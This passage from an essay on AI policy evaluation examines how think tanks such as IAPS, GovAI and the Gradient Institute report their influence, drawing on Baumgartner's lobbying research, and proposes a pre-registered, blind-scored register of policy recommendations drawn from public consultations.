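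The president mattered much more. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that a side seeking change had a 24 per cent chance of getting some within two years, but only 6 per cent if the administration defended the existing policy. The failure of frontier AI bills in Congress under Trump fits this pattern. The campaign to override state AI laws is harder to explain this way, because the White House supported it, and in the study an existing policy had only a 29 per cent chance of surviving when the administration wanted to change it.

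The sample covers only the federal government, and it probably includes too few court cases and technical regulations, because the lobbyists the researchers interviewed dealt mainly with Congress. The Progressive Policy Institute objected that four years is short, and suggested that a longer study might have found a success rate above 50 per cent. This is plausible, because ten issues moved from no change to significant change in the second two years, and another ten would have brought the total to 50 out of 98. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues returned to the same issues 20 years after the original research to ask whether the winners were still winning.

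### What AI policy groups report

AI policy groups mostly report what they did. In its *2025 Year in Review*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) cites more than 40 media features and a class of 29 fellows chosen from over 5,600 applicants. These numbers show that journalists and job-seekers are interested in IAPS, but not whether a government followed its advice.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the institute spent $11.9 million that year, nearly twice as much as in 2024. Its policy chapter covers events, advice to AI companies, and Markus Anderljung's work as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anderljung had earlier led the 2023 white paper on licensing. The chapter does not count how many recommendations officials accepted or rejected. The report is more informative about training, where its figures show that about 60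 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after leaving and about 40 per cent do not.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, tries to measure its influence on policy directly. Its *Impact Report 2025* gives the percentage of one government department's AI guidelines for industry, published between 2019 and 2025, that the institute co-wrote or influenced. Because this measure covers only published guidelines, the percentage would be the same however many of the institute's suggestions for new guidelines the department had rejected.

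These organisations could fairly reply that their reports have other purposes. Bressan and Hoxtell found that think tanks measure their work to account for their money, learn from experience and compete for support. GovAI's stated mission is to inform decision-makers and train people, so the number of fellows directly measures part of that mission. Officials may also want advice to stay private, and a small institute may not be able to afford an evaluator. These are good reasons to accept the reports as records of activity, but they do not justify using them as evidence that a strategy works.

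Funders are partly responsible for what the reports contain. Bressan and Hoxtell note that funders often require think tanks to use simple models in which a paper leads to a meeting and the meeting leads to a policy. The Hewlett Foundation, which funds think tanks, criticised reports that begin by counting papers and events, because a paper rarely leads directly to a policy change.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, in the British Parliament, offers a better model, although it did not work mainly on AI. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, a former organiser writing as weeatquince (2025) re-examined successes the group had claimed in its early impact reports. One claim concerned the Scottish government's 2021 plan for a future generations commissioner. By December 2025 there was still no commissioner, and weeatquince thought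 one was unlikely. The review lowered the plan's importance rating from medium to low. It also cut the estimate of the group's share of the outside work behind the plan from 95 per cent to 45 per cent, because other organisations had kept up the pressure.

The review kept another estimate unchanged, a 95 per cent chance that the plan would not have happened without the group. This probability can be much higher than a group's share of the work. If ten organisations each do about a tenth of the work on a law, and all ten contributions are necessary, each can truthfully say that the law depended on it. A funder who added up their claims would count one law ten times. The percentages are one insider's estimates, so the follow-up is more valuable than the exact scores. weeatquince recommends that policy organisations check their claims again after five and ten years.

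### A register of recommendations

A better study of AI policy would fix its list of proposals before anyone knew what would happen to them. Public consultations could supply the list. Governments often publish the responses with their dates, and the responses contain dull ideas as well as famous ones. The CNAS response to the White House in 2023 and the submissions to the UN's Geneva meeting in 2026 are examples. The study could work as follows:

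1. Researchers choose the consultations in advance and take every response from a think tank or nonprofit, or a random sample of them.
2. They divide each response into recommendations that say who should do what. "Take AI risk seriously" would not qualify, but "require developers to report stolen model weights within 72 hours" would.
3. Two people separately score each recommendation for features such as its cost to developers and whether it would let someone stop a model. They do not know who proposed it or what happened to it.
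4. Other people record the outcome after two, four and eight years, using definitions of adoption and dilution that the researchers fixed at the start.
5. The researchers check whether official drafts or earlier submissions already contained the idea.

Blind scoring matters because someone who knows that a proposal failed may be more inclined to call it expensive. The study should start with new consultations, because anyone qualified to score responses to old ones would recognise the famous proposals. Checking earlier drafts would catch some but not all false claims of credit, because officials can think of an idea without writing it down.

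The register would need to be large. If bold proposals succeed 10 per cent of the time, a sample of 40 would still contain at most one success about 8 per cent of the time. Researchers would need roughly 430 proposals of each kind to distinguish reliably between a success rate of 10 per cent and one of 5 per cent.

Consultations also miss private advice, which may be the most influential kind. The question a government asks limits the answers it gets, so few people would propose a treaty on computing power in a consultation about reporting forms. Think tanks that knew about the register might fill their submissions with easy recommendations to improve their scores. Funding could also be hard to get. According to the preface to *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), reviewers for the National Science Foundation doubted the lobbying study was feasible, and the researchers got full funding only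 after a two-year trial on a small grant. A register of AI recommendations should be easier to build, because organisations have already written the submissions.

Existing records could supply some of the outcomes, but they leave out many proposals. AGORA, the database that lists Biden's order as defunct, collects laws and similar documents, so it misses the many recommendations that never get as far as a bill. Progress reports miss proposals that the government never committed to. In January 2026 the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reviewed the AI commitments that the British government had made a year earlier. The firm noted that stronger AI legislation was not among them, so a review of those commitments could not count its absence as a failure.
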